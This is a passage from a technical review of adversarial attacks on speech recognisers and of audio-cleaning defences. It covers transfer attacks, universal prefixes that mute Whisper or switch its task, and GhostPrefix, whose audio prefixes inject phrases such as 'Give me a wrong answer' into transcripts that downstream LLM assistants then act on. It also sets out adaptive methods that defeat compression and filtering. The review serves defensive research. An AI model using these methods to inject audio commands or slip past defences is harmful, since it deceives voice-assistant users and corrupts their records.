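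The researchers altered 85 recordings at an SNR of about 30 dB, using a modified version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. They minimised the summed losses of two surrogates, a wav2vec 2.0 model and a HuBERT model, and used a third model to choose the best perturbation. They kept the cap on the perturbation fixed instead of lowering it step by step, which greatly improved transfer. During the optimisation they also used dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. These measures all help keep the perturbation from fitting one model too closely.

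They then tried the recordings on 12 other models. Six of these had been through self-supervised pretraining on all or part of the audiobook collection used to pretrain the surrogates, and they output between 50% and 81% of the target words correctly. Two models with self-supervised pretraining on different or broader data output about 20% correctly, and the four without self-supervised pretraining output 6% to 8%.

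Those 12 models differ in many ways besides pretraining, so Olivier and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with wav2vec 2.0 models. One model was pretrained and then trained on ten hours of labelled speech, while another of the same design had no pretraining but 960 hours of labelled speech. Both had word error rates of about 11% on clean speech. Attacks prepared on two larger pretrained models got about 43% of the target's characters right on the pretrained model but only 7% to 11% on the other. Two random sentences share 15% to 20% of their characters by this measure, so the attacks failed completely on the model without pretraining. Between two models without pretraining, attacks got 19% of the characters right in one direction and 23% in the other, which is at best slightly above chance.

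Olivier and colleagues suggest that a targeted attack can transfer only if the two models rely on many of the same features, and that self-supervised pretraining makes this more likely. Models that learn only from transcripts may reach similar accuracy with quite different features. The comparison is good evidence that pretraining matters, but weaker evidence that shared features are the reason.

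The two sets of results are more compatible than they look. The survey found no transfer between recurrent recognisers trained from scratch, and Olivier's group found almost none between newer networks trained from scratch. Olivier's group also measured success differently, as a share of words or characters. An attacker who gets half the words of a sentence right will rarely get the exact sentence, so the transfer rates would be lower by Carlini and Wagner's standard, perhaps much lower.

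A fair test would run the same attack on both kinds of recogniser and count only exact matches. It should also include surrogates whose pretraining data don't overlap with the target's, because transfer was much weaker where the data differed. If transfer from those surrogates stayed weak, the danger would come more from pretraining on the same few speech datasets than from self-supervision itself.

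### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have tried to exploit shared features deliberately. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) describes an attack that steers the perturbation towards low-level acoustic features taken from speech representation models. It reports significantly better transfer to two commercial services and one leading open recogniser. That would extend the problem beyond models with the same pretraining, though the improvement gives little indication of how dependable such an attack is.

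Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, aim to ruin the transcript of live speech, with no target phrase. The attacker can't optimise a perturbation for words nobody has spoken yet, so their system transcribes the first few seconds and uses a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how the sentence continues. A small network then turns the sound and the text into a perturbation for a three-second stretch of the speech that follows. They tested the system on audio files, at an SNR of 20 dB.

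The highest word error rate, 35.6% compared with 2% on clean speech, required access to the target model, because the researchers trained the network with gradients from the same wav2vec 2.0 model they attacked. It also assumes that the perturbation starts as soon as the listening stops, but the system takes 0.6 seconds on average to produce one. With the same one second of listening, the error rate was 16.3% with a half-second delay and 18.9% with a one-second delay.

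It is also unclear how much the predictions contribute. With no delay, the attack did better with the predicted text than without any text. But at the half-second delay and one second of listening, it did better without text, at 19.6%. When Xie and colleagues replaced the predictions with a transcript of what the speaker actually said next, the attack was usually weaker. The text helps in some settings, but apparently not because the predictions are accurate.

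In the experiment relevant to an attacker without access, the attack was trained on one model and used against another, with no delay. Audio prepared for wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's error rate from about 2% to between 9% and 19%, and audio prepared for HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's to between 4% and 12%. White noise at the same level had almost no effect on wav2vec 2.0, so this does look like transfer. The error rate of a small version of Whisper stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its 4% on clean speech.

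Xie and colleagues think that Whisper's decoder can use context to correct local damage, and that its large labelled training set and its mel features also help. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because Whisper differs from the other two models in all three respects.

It also doesn't rule out untargeted attacks that transfer from one family of models to another. Olivier and colleagues' quieter perturbations caused word error rates of 63% to 91% on three models that had no self-supervised pretraining and had error rates below 4% on clean speech. But their attack was much more thorough, because it optimised every recording for 10,000 steps with the whole utterance available, while Xie's system has to produce its perturbation immediately for speech it hasn't received.

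### When the hidden model is a public one

An attacker who can't inspect a product may still be able to get the model inside it, because companies can build on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or Whisper, whose parameters anyone can download. If a service runs one of these models unchanged, an attacker who guesses which one can use its full gradient to prepare audio, without making thousands of queries or training a surrogate model.

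Adapting a public model with private data offers only partial protection. Olivier and colleagues compared recognisers built from the same pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model, each trained further on 1, 10 or 960 hours of labelled speech. Audio made for one version produced 43% to 81% of the target text's characters on another. An attacker could train such a version without access to the company's own. Judging how exposed a service is therefore requires knowing which public model it started from, as well as whether its parameters are secret.

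The same applies to audio-language models, many of which contain a public speech encoder. Hidden instructions that Chen, Wang and colleagues made for such models in 2026 also worked on commercial services.

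## One sound that works on any speech

Most of the attacks so far require the recording in advance, because the attacker tunes the perturbation to it. Live speech can't be recorded in advance, so Xie and colleagues predicted what the speaker would say next. A universal perturbation doesn't require prediction, because it is one fixed sound that works on recordings the attacker has never heard.

### What "universal" means

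To find such a sound, the attacker minimises the loss over a whole collection of recordings $D$ instead of one:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{x \in D} \ell\big(T(\delta, x),\ t\big) \quad \text{such that } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the target phrase and $T$ is how the attacker combines the sound with the speech, either by mixing $\delta$ into $x$ or by playing $\delta$ before $x$. For an untargeted attack, the attacker maximises the loss on the correct transcript. The method is much like expectation over transformation, but it uses different recordings instead of different rooms. The attacker then has to test the sound on recordings outside $D$, since it may work only on the recordings used to make it.

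*Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows how much it helps to optimise a perturbation over many recordings instead of one. Lu, Han and colleagues tuned five perturbations, each on a single recording, to produce an empty transcript. On two sets of unseen recordings, these worked 0.7% and 2.7% of the time on average. A perturbation optimised over a large training set, with the same goal and the same recogniser, worked more than 99% of the time.

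A sound that is universal in this sense works on any speech, but it may still have to start exactly when the speech does. A sound that works at any moment may only be able to trigger one of ten fixed commands. When Carlini and Wagner asked about universal perturbations, they imagined a sound that would work on any speech, at any moment, and for any target the attacker chose.

### Causing errors, and triggering commands

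*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* addresses the easiest version of the problem, making DeepSpeech transcribe speech incorrectly. The perturbation is about nine seconds long, and the researchers cut it to fit each recording. Their algorithm goes through 5,000 Common Voice recordings in turn. Whenever the perturbation fails on a recording, the algorithm searches for a small change that makes it work, adds that change, and reduces the result if needed to stay under the loudness cap. An attack counts as a success if the number of character edits between the old and new transcripts exceeds half the length of the old one.

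The perturbation succeeded on 89% of unseen recordings at a mean distortion of −32 dB, and on 56% at −42 dB. Random noise with the same peak succeeded much less often. Carlini and Wagner needed about −31 dB on average, so causing errors in most recordings takes roughly as much distortion as making a system transcribe one recording as a chosen phrase.

The same sound also succeeded on 42% of recordings with a second recogniser, based on a different network called WaveNet, and on 63% when the sound was slightly louder. The paper doesn't report how random noise affected that recogniser, so some of these successes may be due to added noise rather than to the attack transferring.

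This perturbation plays over the whole utterance, and in the tests it always began with the recording. In *AdvPulse*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) used a pulse of less than a second. They averaged the loss over random delays as well as over recordings, so that the pulse would work wherever it fell in the speech. They report average success rates of over 89.6% indoors and 76.0% inside a vehicle with loud engine and road noise.

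But according to Liu and colleagues, one of the models in those tests identifies speakers and the other sorts commands into ten classes. Neither model outputs sentences, so an attacker can only choose a label from a short list, as Alzantot and colleagues did with single words.

### Three designs, two ways to add the sound

Lu's group tried to make full speech recognisers output text chosen by the attacker. They trained an encoder-decoder model, a transducer and a CTC model with essentially the same encoder, so that differences in the results would mostly reflect how each design turns audio frames into text. They then made four-second sounds and either mixed them into the speech or played them before it. The ranges in the table cover two test sets.

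| Design | Target | Mixed into the speech | Played before the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | Empty transcript | over 99% | over 99% |
| | "thank you" | about 99% | over 99% |
| Transducer | Empty transcript | 15–19% | 41–47% |
| | "thank you" | 2–3% | 36–38% |
| CTC | Empty transcript | 3–5% | about 1% |
| | "thank you" | 0% | 0–0.1% |

Lu and colleagues ignored audibility and let the sound use the full range of a 16-bit file. The sound they mixed into the speech to attack the transducer peaked about twice as high as the speech and still mostly failed. The encoder-decoder model was far easier to attack. A prefix that peaked 30 dB below the speech silenced it.

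They blame attention, the mechanism by which the decoder decides which parts of the recording to use for each token. In an attacked example, the attention stayed on the start of the recording, where the adversarial sound was. The decoder wrote the target phrase and ended the transcript before reaching the rest of the speech.

A CTC model or a transducer works through the frames in order, so it still has to process the clean speech after the sound stops. When the sound was mixed into the speech, the attack on the transducer succeeded much less often on utterances longer than four seconds. A prefix, which plays before the speech, worked about equally well at every length. Lu's group suspects the prefix puts the transducer into a bad internal state before the speech begins.

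Even four seconds of ordinary silence before the speech raised the encoder-decoder model's word error rate from 4.9% to 11.9% on the cleaner test set, while the CTC model's stayed at 3.6%.

CTC models seem hard to control with a universal perturbation, but not hard to disrupt with one. When the researchers aimed only to cause errors, the CTC model did worst of the three, with word error rates of 106% and 121%. However, they set no practical limit on loudness in most of their experiments, so the noise may simply have drowned out the speech.

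The choice of target is also limited. On the encoder-decoder model, a prefix for "to be or not to be" worked 67% to 72% of the time. Adding "that is the question" cut this to about 2%, and a 26-word sentence never worked. Rare words were harder too. "Carpe diem" is as short as "thank you" but needed a much louder prefix and worked less often. So in 2021, the answer to Carlini and Wagner's question was yes for a few common words on one design, with no limit on loudness, and no for most sentences.

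### A sound for the end of the transcript

Whisper has the same kind of decoder, and its end-of-text token is an even shorter target than "thank you". The token represents no sound, but the model still assigns it a probability at each step. That probability depends on the audio, so an attacker can follow its gradient, just as with a word.

A single win is enough, because decoding then stops. Silencing ten seconds of speech in DeepSpeech means controlling all 500 frames, while in Whisper the attacker only has to change the first token. Raina and colleagues look for the prefix $\delta$ that does this over many recordings $x_j$:

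$$\text{maximise } \sum_j \log P\big(y_1 = \text{end of text} \mid \delta \oplus x_j\big)$$

where $\delta \oplus x_j$ is the prefix followed by the recording. They limited the prefix to 0.64 seconds and to 2% of the largest amplitude a file can hold. They tested eight Whisper models, the English-only and multilingual versions of four sizes, and made a separate prefix for each. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of unseen audiobook clips produced an empty transcript. A random sound of the same length had no such effect.

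The attack failed mostly on long utterances. With the smallest multilingual model, the clips that resisted it produced about 75 words without the prefix, compared with 18 for the others. The prefix still removed most of the text from the resistant clips, leaving 11 words on average. With the medium model, it left 25 of 43 words in such clips. This is a weakness for anyone trying to hide a long recording, though even the longest clips tested were short compared with a meeting.

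The prefixes worked nearly as well on other kinds of English speech, silencing at least 92% of clips from TED talks, BBC programmes and volunteers' recordings. They were much less reliable when the researchers set Whisper to translate foreign speech into English. The smallest model still fell silent on more than 94% of clips, but the medium model did so on only 11% to 51%, depending on the language.

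The main limit is transfer between models. Raina's group trained one prefix to work on several Whisper models, but they think a prefix is unlikely to work on a model it wasn't trained on. They also tested only with audio files. They call the prefix imperceptible, although it would probably sound like a short burst of static. Speech does little to mask a sound that plays before it, so to avoid suspicion a prefix depends more on being short and quiet, or on sounding harmless.

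Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, found that the prefix could be quieter still, at least on small models. At a quarter of the amplitude, it silenced the smallest English-only model on every test clip and the "small" one on 98%. They also tried a less demanding attack, partial suppression, which rewards the end-of-text token anywhere among the first few tokens, so a transcript could begin correctly and then break off.

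The evidence for partial suppression is thin, though they call it promising. Partial suppression did much worse than full suppression on the "small" model, apparently because the optimisation didn't converge. On the smallest model, they argue for a further cut in amplitude because the word error rate was still 97%. Yet at that setting only 9% of transcripts were empty, the average transcript was about a tenth shorter, and another measure of similarity to the correct text had barely changed. It's hard to see how all of these figures could be right. Most of the results also come from single runs.

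Their timing test is more useful. When they inserted the silencing sound half a second into the recording instead of at the start, its success rate fell from at least 98% to 8% on one model and to below 1% on the other. Results at later positions were erratic, and the sound sometimes worked well again. The sound seems to need to come first, although it doesn't need to match the words that follow it.

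### Switching Whisper to another task

An attacker who controls only the audio can also target Whisper's task setting (transcribe or translate), even though they cannot change the token that sets it. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, overrode the setting with an audio prefix. They first ran the medium-sized model in translation mode and saved its English output for each foreign-language recording. They then searched for a prefix that made these outputs as likely as possible when the model was set to transcribe.

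With French speech, a prefix as short and quiet as the one that mutes Whisper made the model output English for about 43% of clips. Allowing ten times the amplitude raised this to 62%. The strongest version reached 98%, but it lasted 5.12 seconds and its amplitude cap was twice the maximum an ordinary audio file can hold, so its loudness was effectively unlimited.

Almost every transcript was clearly either English or French, and a stronger prefix only increased the share in English. The translations from French were about as good as those from Whisper's real translation mode. The strongest prefixes also produced English for over 95% of German, Russian and Korean clips, but the translations were worse. For Russian, 167 translations began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one without the attack, apparently because the model transcribed the prefix itself as those words.

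The attacker can only switch the model to a task it has learned, which for Whisper means translation into English. Raina and Gales expect the problem to grow as speech models take on more tasks. This attack does little harm to a captioning service, but a model that follows arbitrary instructions gives an attacker many more settings to override.

### GhostPrefix

*GhostPrefix*, a 2026 paper released before peer review, makes the broadest claims for universal prefixes. Liu and colleagues used one method for three goals. They made a separate prefix for each model and goal, with full access to the model's parameters, and tested the prefixes on audiobook clips.

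| Mode | Intended transcript | Recognisers tested | Average result on files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | A chosen phrase, then what the speaker really said | 13 | 97.6% begin with the phrase |
| Targeted | A chosen sentence and nothing else | 8 | 93.4% match exactly |
| Untargeted | Anything wrong | 8 | Word error rate of 118% |

The 13 recognisers are five CTC models and eight encoder-decoder models, six of them versions of Whisper. The paper presents all three modes as working across diverse designs, but it reports the targeted and untargeted modes only for the encoder-decoder models. (The eight targeted results in fact average about 94.4%, slightly more than the figure the paper gives.)

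In prompted mode, the attacker trains an audio prefix of 1 to 1.5 seconds to make the model output "Give me a wrong answer" followed by its normal transcript of the clean speech, so training also penalises errors in the real words. Measured against their normal transcripts, the CTC models got 1% to 4% of the words after the phrase wrong, and the Whisper models got 10% to 21% wrong.

This attack worked well on CTC models, which had resisted Lu's prefixes, because the two attacks have different goals. A prefix meant to replace the speech has to suppress everything that comes after it. One that adds a phrase only needs to control the output during its own second or so, and the speech that follows has little influence on those frames. For a CTC model, this is close to Carlini and Wagner's attack on a short stretch of noise.

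The prefix also has to be long enough. For the "base" version of Whisper, the success rate fell from 99% with a one-second prefix to 45% with half a second and almost zero with a quarter of a second.

In targeted mode, the prefix makes the decoder write "OK Google, browse to evil.com" and then end the transcript, which combines Lu's attack with the muting of Whisper. The prefix lasted 1.75 to 3 seconds and worked on 84% to 99.6% of clips, with the lowest rate on Whisper large-v3.

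The phrases in Liu's paper have at most five or six words, so the experiments don't establish the group's claim that an attacker could use any other sentence. In Lu's experiments, success collapsed between six words and ten. Newer models and a better optimiser may have moved that limit, but somebody would need to test longer targets to find out.

In **untargeted mode**, the optimiser pushes the encoder's output as far as it can from its output for clean speech. On the largest Whisper models, this worked far better than trying to make the correct words unlikely, raising the error rate from 16% to 103% on large-v3. The average of 118% was raised substantially by two models from Meta's Omnilingual family, at 151% and 181%. All six Whisper models were within a few points of 100%, the score an empty transcript would get. The paper doesn't break the errors down, so many of these transcripts may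 have been blank or nearly so.

### GhostPrefix through a loudspeaker

To prepare the prefixes for playback, Liu's group trained them with measured room echoes, noise, random filtering and up to two seconds of silence on either side. They started from a phone notification tone or a car horn and kept the prefix close to the original sound, so that people might take it for an ordinary one.

Their average success rates cover only a few models, not 13: 91.5% on three models for the prompted mode and 89.5% on two for the targeted mode. Both averages combine results from an office, a flat and a car. In the moving car, the rates fell to between 73% and 83%. Indoors, the loudspeaker was 20 cm from the victim's laptop for the prompted mode and 10 cm for the targeted mode. *Metamorph* worked at 5 metres, but its attacker also supplied the speech. The indoor tests used only two recordings of speech,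 but they tested each model with several phrases and dozens of plays.

Five people also spoke freely to a laptop running Whisper while a loudspeaker played the prefix, and the attack still worked consistently. The researchers describe the method as "truly synchronization-free", but in these trials they played the prefix as someone began to speak or during a natural pause. An attacker would have to wait for a gap, or play the sound repeatedly and hope it falls in one.

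Listeners found the prefixes a bit strange. Twenty people, told that all the clips were everyday sounds, rated genuine ones 4.1 out of 5 for naturalness and the prefixes 2.4 to 2.9, near the scale's midpoint of "unsure". Many people might ignore such a sound in a busy office, but these listeners were asked directly about artificiality, so their ratings can't show how many would.

### From the transcript to the assistant

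Liu's group then tried the prompted mode on two open-source programs that use Whisper. One is a voice assistant that passes the transcript to the language model Llama 3.1. When asked for the capital of the United States while a loudspeaker played the prefix for "Give me a wrong answer", the assistant replied Albuquerque, New Mexico. The other program, Meetily, writes meeting notes. A prefix played shortly before the end of a recorded meeting added "Next week's meeting is cancelled" to the transcript, and the cancellation then appeared in the summary.

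These are single demonstrations, so they give no success rate. They do show that the language model can act on a false phrase without being attacked itself. In both programs, it received ordinary text with nothing to mark the words that nobody had spoken.

During the first demonstration, Zoom was transcribing the same conversation and did not pick up the false phrase. Liu's group take this as confirmation that people wouldn't hear it either, but Zoom's transcript comes from another speech recogniser. More likely, the prefix didn't transfer to a model it wasn't made for. Raina's group and Wong and Shen found the same lack of transfer even between sizes of Whisper. *GhostPrefix* does not systematically test transfer to closed services.

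The paper discusses defences but gives no measurements of them. It says that short clicks or claps over the prefix noticeably reduced its success, whereas steady noise, which the prefix was trained to withstand, made little difference. It also says that any universal sound has a drawback, because the attacker keeps using the same one. A service that compared the first second of many recordings might detect the repetition, though it would also find many genuine notification tones.

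## Defences that alter the audio before transcription

If a little noise or compression can undo an adversarial example, a service could add noise to every recording, or compress it, before transcribing it. The case for this defence has four premises: mild distortion stops an adversarial perturbation from working, ordinary speech can still be transcribed after the same distortion, the recogniser outputs what the speaker really said once the perturbation stops working, and the attacker can't prepare for the distortion.

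In the quietest attacks, the model scores the target phrase only slightly above the alternatives, whereas it usually scores the right letters in clear speech far above them. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to change the transcript of ordinary speech could still remove the target phrase.

But an attacker can make audio that still works after small alterations. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) describes targeted audio optimised on several different surrogate models at once, so that it doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. Smoothing the waveform had minimal effect on this audio.

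### What each transformation removes

Added noise removes nothing. It moves every sample by a small random amount, which is enough to upset a narrow win.

Smoothing replaces each sample with the average or median of itself and its neighbours, which weakens rapid changes. In audio sampled 16,000 times a second, averaging three neighbouring samples cuts the amplitude of an 8,000 Hz tone by two thirds and that of a 500 Hz tone by about 1%.

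Downsampling audio to 8,000 samples a second and then restoring the original rate removes everything above 4,000 Hz. This would remove most of the random noise in Taori's attack, but little of Yakura and Sakuma's perturbation, which stayed below that limit.

Quantisation rounds each sample to a multiple of some number, such as 256. Samples of 1,000 and 1,100 both become 1,024, so a perturbation of 100 added to the first disappears. But if the original sample is 1,100, the same perturbation takes it to 1,200, which rounds to 1,280 instead of 1,024, so the perturbation grows from 100 to 256. Quantisation therefore erases a small perturbation at most samples and enlarges it at a few.

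MP3 compression discards sounds that are masked by louder ones, which is where some attackers hide their perturbations. Adaptive Multi-Rate (AMR), a codec for mobile phone calls, is designed for speech and reproduces other sounds less well.

A generative model can go further and rebuild the recording as the kind of speech it has learned to produce.

### Whether the original words come back

*ADAGIO* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) tested both codecs on 500 recordings altered with Carlini and Wagner's method. DeepSpeech output the attacker's phrase 92% of the time without compression and never when either codec was used.

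The results gave much less support to the third premise. MP3 reduced the word error rate on the attacked recordings from 129% to 78%, and AMR reduced it to 67%, but DeepSpeech's error rate on the unaltered recordings was only 37%. Compression had turned a targeted attack into an untargeted one, which is enough to block a false command such as "open the door" but leaves too many errors for usable captions.

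Compression also raised the error rate on recordings that had not been attacked, to 40% with MP3 and 49% with AMR, the codec that recovered more of the attacked speech.

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that the effects of altering the audio depend heavily on the recordings. On audiobook speech, rounding sample values to multiples of 256 cut errors in attacked audio by 72% and increased those in clean audio by 13%. On Common Voice, it cut errors in attacked audio by only 26% and increased those in clean audio by 56%. Downsampling nearly quadrupled the errors on clean audiobook speech.

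They also tried an autoencoder, a network trained to compress sound and rebuild it. On the audiobook speech, it increased transcription errors almost tenfold for clean audio and barely reduced them for attacked audio.

The simple transformations did best against Alzantot's attack on single words, cutting its success rate from 84% to between 2% and 3%. But Yang and colleagues had limited the attack to changing each sample by at most 5 units. When a service rounds samples to multiples of 256, a change of 5 alters the rounded value of only about one sample in 50.

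### Attacks that allow for the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. If $g$ is the transformation, the attacker includes it in the search:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell\big(g(x+\delta),\ t\big)$$

To get past such a defence, the attacker looks for audio that produces the target phrase $t$ after the transformation. Averaging, filtering and resampling are made up of additions and multiplications, so the attacker can compute gradients through them, as through a room's echo. If the transformation is random, the attacker can use expectation over transformation. Attacks built for loudspeakers already use much of this method.

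In 2018, before most of these defences existed, Carlini and Wagner used expectation over transformation to make adversarial audio that survived random noise at −30 dB. To survive the noise, the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder, which roughly triples its peak amplitude.

MP3 is harder to include because rounding leaves no useful gradient. Suppose a codec rounds the strength of a frequency to the nearest multiple of 10, and the attacker needs a component at 42 to come out as 60. The output is 40 at both 42 and 43, so the true gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to change the component.

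Carlini and Wagner got around this with the straight-through estimator. They ran the real codec and calculated the loss on its output, but computed the gradient as if the codec had changed nothing:

$$\nabla_x\, \ell\big(\text{MP3}(x),\ t\big) \approx \nabla_z\, \ell(z,\ t)\Big|_{z=\text{MP3}(x)}$$

In the example, this gradient points upwards. The steps to 43 and 44 don't change the output, but it jumps to 50 once the component passes 45 and to 60 once it passes 55. Many of the individual steps are wrong, but together they lead to the target. The approximation works because the codec's output follows its input over any range wider than one rounding step, as it must to avoid ruining the recording. Any defence that preserves speech must have the same property to some extent, so the approximation isn't specific to MP3.

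The approximation is worst for sounds that MP3 discards completely. Making such a sound louder has no effect until the codec starts to keep it. This is probably part of the reason the MP3-resistant perturbations were about 15 dB louder, with more than five times the peak amplitude. Carlini and Wagner don't report a success rate for them.

Das and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their tests because they found them prohibitively slow and often unable to converge. The two papers don't strictly contradict each other, since an attack can be possible and still fail often. But a 0% success rate for attacks that ignore the codec is weak evidence that the defence works, because a method for dealing with MP3 was already public. Yang and colleagues did test adaptive attacks on their four transformations and found all four easy to get past.

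Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, tested five simple transformations on a model that recognises ten spoken digits: downsampling, two kinds of smoothing and two frequency filters. The attacker only had to make the model choose a wrong digit. Under a 100-step adaptive attack, the model's accuracy was at most 1% with any of the transformations, about the same as with no defence. The attacker didn't need a louder perturbation, presumably because a wrong digit is much easier to get than an exact sentence.

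### Rebuilding the speech with a diffusion model

Wu and colleagues' own defence, AudioPure, uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into speech by removing a little noise at a time. AudioPure first adds noise $z$ to the incoming audio $x'$:

$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\;x' + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\;z$$

The number of steps $n$ sets how much noise the defence adds, through the constant $\bar\alpha_n$. The diffusion model then removes noise for the same number of steps, restoring what it can of the speech. With three steps and the model's usual settings, the added noise has an average level of about 0.024 on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1. The attacker's perturbation in the main test was at most 0.002, so the noise is about 12 times larger and masks it.

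Under the 100-step attack, the digit model with AudioPure was 84% accurate. On clean speech it scored 97%, compared with 100% without the defence. The attacker computed gradients through the whole diffusion process, and neither more steps nor more averaging over the random noise made the attack much stronger. This test is much better evidence than one against an attacker who doesn't account for the defence, although it covers only ten words and quiet perturbations.

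Wu and colleagues also varied the amount of purification against a weaker, 10-step attack. When the perturbation was eight times larger, accuracy was 53% with three purification steps and 69% with the best setting they tried. But ten purification steps reduced accuracy to 67% even against the original quiet perturbation, because the added noise also covered the speech.

Sentences have more detail that a purifier can remove. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024), Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues put the same kind of purifier in front of DeepSpeech and attacked 900 Common Voice recordings with Carlini and Wagner's method. The results below are for clips of three to four seconds, with accuracy measured as 100% minus the character error rate.

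| Purification steps | Accuracy on clean speech | Accuracy on attacked speech | Attacker's phrase output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 21% | 91% |
| 1 | 76% | 35% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 56% | 46% | 0% |

Kühne and colleagues conclude that two steps completely defend against the attack, but this is true only in the sense that the attacker's phrase never appears. Two steps raise the character error rate on clean speech from 14% to 33% and still leave most of the attacked speech wrongly transcribed. With more steps, accuracy on clean and attacked speech converges, mainly because clean speech gets worse.

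The attacker in this test also did not account for the purifier, so the 0% is comparable to the result in *ADAGIO*, not to AudioPure's 84%. Neither experiment shows how well purification protects whole sentences against an adaptive attack.

A later system, WavePurifier, applies diffusion in a hierarchical process designed for longer utterances, according to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). The same paper notes that purifiers built for speech recognition aim to keep the words intelligible and may remove the faint traces that reveal synthetic speech. A bank that purified its calls before checking them for cloned voices could therefore make that check less reliable.

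### Forcing the attacker to be heard

*Dompteur*, from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, assumes that some attacks will always succeed. It argues that nobody can limit how much a real attacker changes a recording, since the attacker could always replace it with the spoken command. The defence therefore aims to make successful attacks audible.

Their system removes sounds that people can't hear and retrains the recogniser, Kaldi, on what is left. One filter keeps only frequencies between 200 and 7,000 Hz. The other uses the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression. If $S(n,k)$ is the level of the sound at moment $n$ and frequency $k$, and $H(n,k)$ is the threshold there, the filter deletes the sound when

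$$S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi$$

With $\Phi$ at zero, it deletes what people can't hear. Higher values also delete quiet sounds that people can hear.

Ordinary Kaldi depended on inaudible sound. Filtering the input without retraining raised its word error rate from 5.9% to 8.7%. After retraining with both filters, the rate was 6.1%. With the frequency filter alone, it was 5.55%, slightly below the original.

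The researchers first tried their group's masked attack from 2018, which produced no working examples against the filtered system. This is direct evidence that filtering removes masked perturbations when the attacker doesn't know about the filter.

They then designed an adaptive attack that puts the perturbation only in the parts of the sound that the defence doesn't delete. They ran it on 50 recordings, always with the target "send secret financial report", and kept the best result from four optimiser settings. The attack worked on all 50 recordings with $\Phi$ at zero, 46 at 6 dB, 27 at 9 dB, 2 at 12 dB and none at 14 dB.

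Removing only inaudible sound did little to stop the attacker. The mean segmental signal-to-noise ratio was 3.4 dB with $\Phi$ at zero, compared with 5.8 dB for an unmasked attack on ordinary Kaldi and 8.7 dB for a masked one. Most of the protection came from deleting sound that people can hear, which also makes transcription less accurate. The word error rate was 7.8% with $\Phi$ at 14 dB. The researchers recommended settings of 12 dB and above, which they reported reduced accuracy by at least 1.8 percentage points.

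The paper's headline figure is a perturbation 24 dB louder than in masked attacks on ordinary Kaldi, but it comes from the 12 dB setting, where only two attacks succeeded. The 9 dB setting had 27 successes and gives a better-supported estimate of about 16 dB.

Narrowing the frequency band was less useful. When the researchers turned off the hearing filter and kept only 300 to 3,000 Hz, 11 of 20 attacks still worked, at nearly the same loudness as with wider bands. The attacker moved the perturbation into the remaining frequencies.

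In an online listening test, 355 people rated the sound quality of attacks on *Dompteur* clearly worse than that of the original audio and of masked attacks on ordinary Kaldi. But people who hear an attack don't necessarily suspect one, and listeners to *Metamorph* heard the noise but mostly blamed the equipment. *Dompteur* describes its defence as a first step towards the ultimate goal of making an attacker change the sound so much that people hear the hidden command itself.

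They tested only audio files fed directly to the recogniser, and they used only Kaldi, trained on 81 hours of newspaper text read aloud. They expect attacks played through a loudspeaker to need even more noise, in which case a milder filter might be enough, but they didn't test this.

### Tests on Whisper in 2026

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several transformations on the "small" version of Whisper, including AudioPure and those from *WaveGuard* (2021), a framework designed mainly to detect attacks. The attacker had access to Whisper's parameters, did not account for any defence, and aimed only to cause errors. The table shows word error rates on English audiobook speech.

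| Attack | No defence | Low-pass filter | *WaveGuard* | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Basic gradient attack | 61% | 16% | 15% | 8% |
| Gradient attack designed to transfer | 79% | 42% | 55% | 42% |
| Prefix that mutes Whisper | 99.5% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Altered speech features | 75% | 68% | 57% | 71% |

Whisper recovers much better than DeepSpeech did. With AudioPure, the basic attack raised the error rate only about two percentage points above that of clean speech, and the muting prefix raised it even less. A prefix trained to survive noise and filtering, as in *GhostPrefix*, might do better, but Liao and colleagues didn't test one. The attack designed to transfer survived all three defences much better than the basic one, which fits the earlier evidence that perturbations are less fragile when they don't depend closely on one model.

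The last attack in the table is Liao and colleagues' own. Instead of adding a signal to the recording, they convert the speech into features with a pretrained network, change the features slightly, and use a vocoder, a network that turns features into sound, to produce a new recording:

$$x' = V\big(E(x) + \delta\big)$$

Here $E$ is the network that extracts the features and $V$ is the vocoder. This attack changes the speech itself, so a purifier that restores natural-sounding speech is unlikely to remove the change. The usual argument for purification assumes that the attack adds a quiet signal to clean speech. Resynthesis alone doesn't explain the errors, since the error rate was only 6.6% when the researchers removed the part of the optimisation that aims to cause mistakes.

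Ten volunteers judged 86% of the altered clips indistinguishable from the originals, and got about 5% of the words wrong when transcribing the altered speech. The study is small, and the attack can't make Whisper output a chosen phrase. The results still show that a defence can fail against an attacker who knows nothing about it, if the defence was designed for a different kind of attack.

The Mandarin results in the same paper need more caution. With AudioPure, the character error rate was 28% on clean speech but 6% on the same speech with the muting prefix. The prefix is very unlikely to have improved the transcripts, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

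### What a transformation is worth

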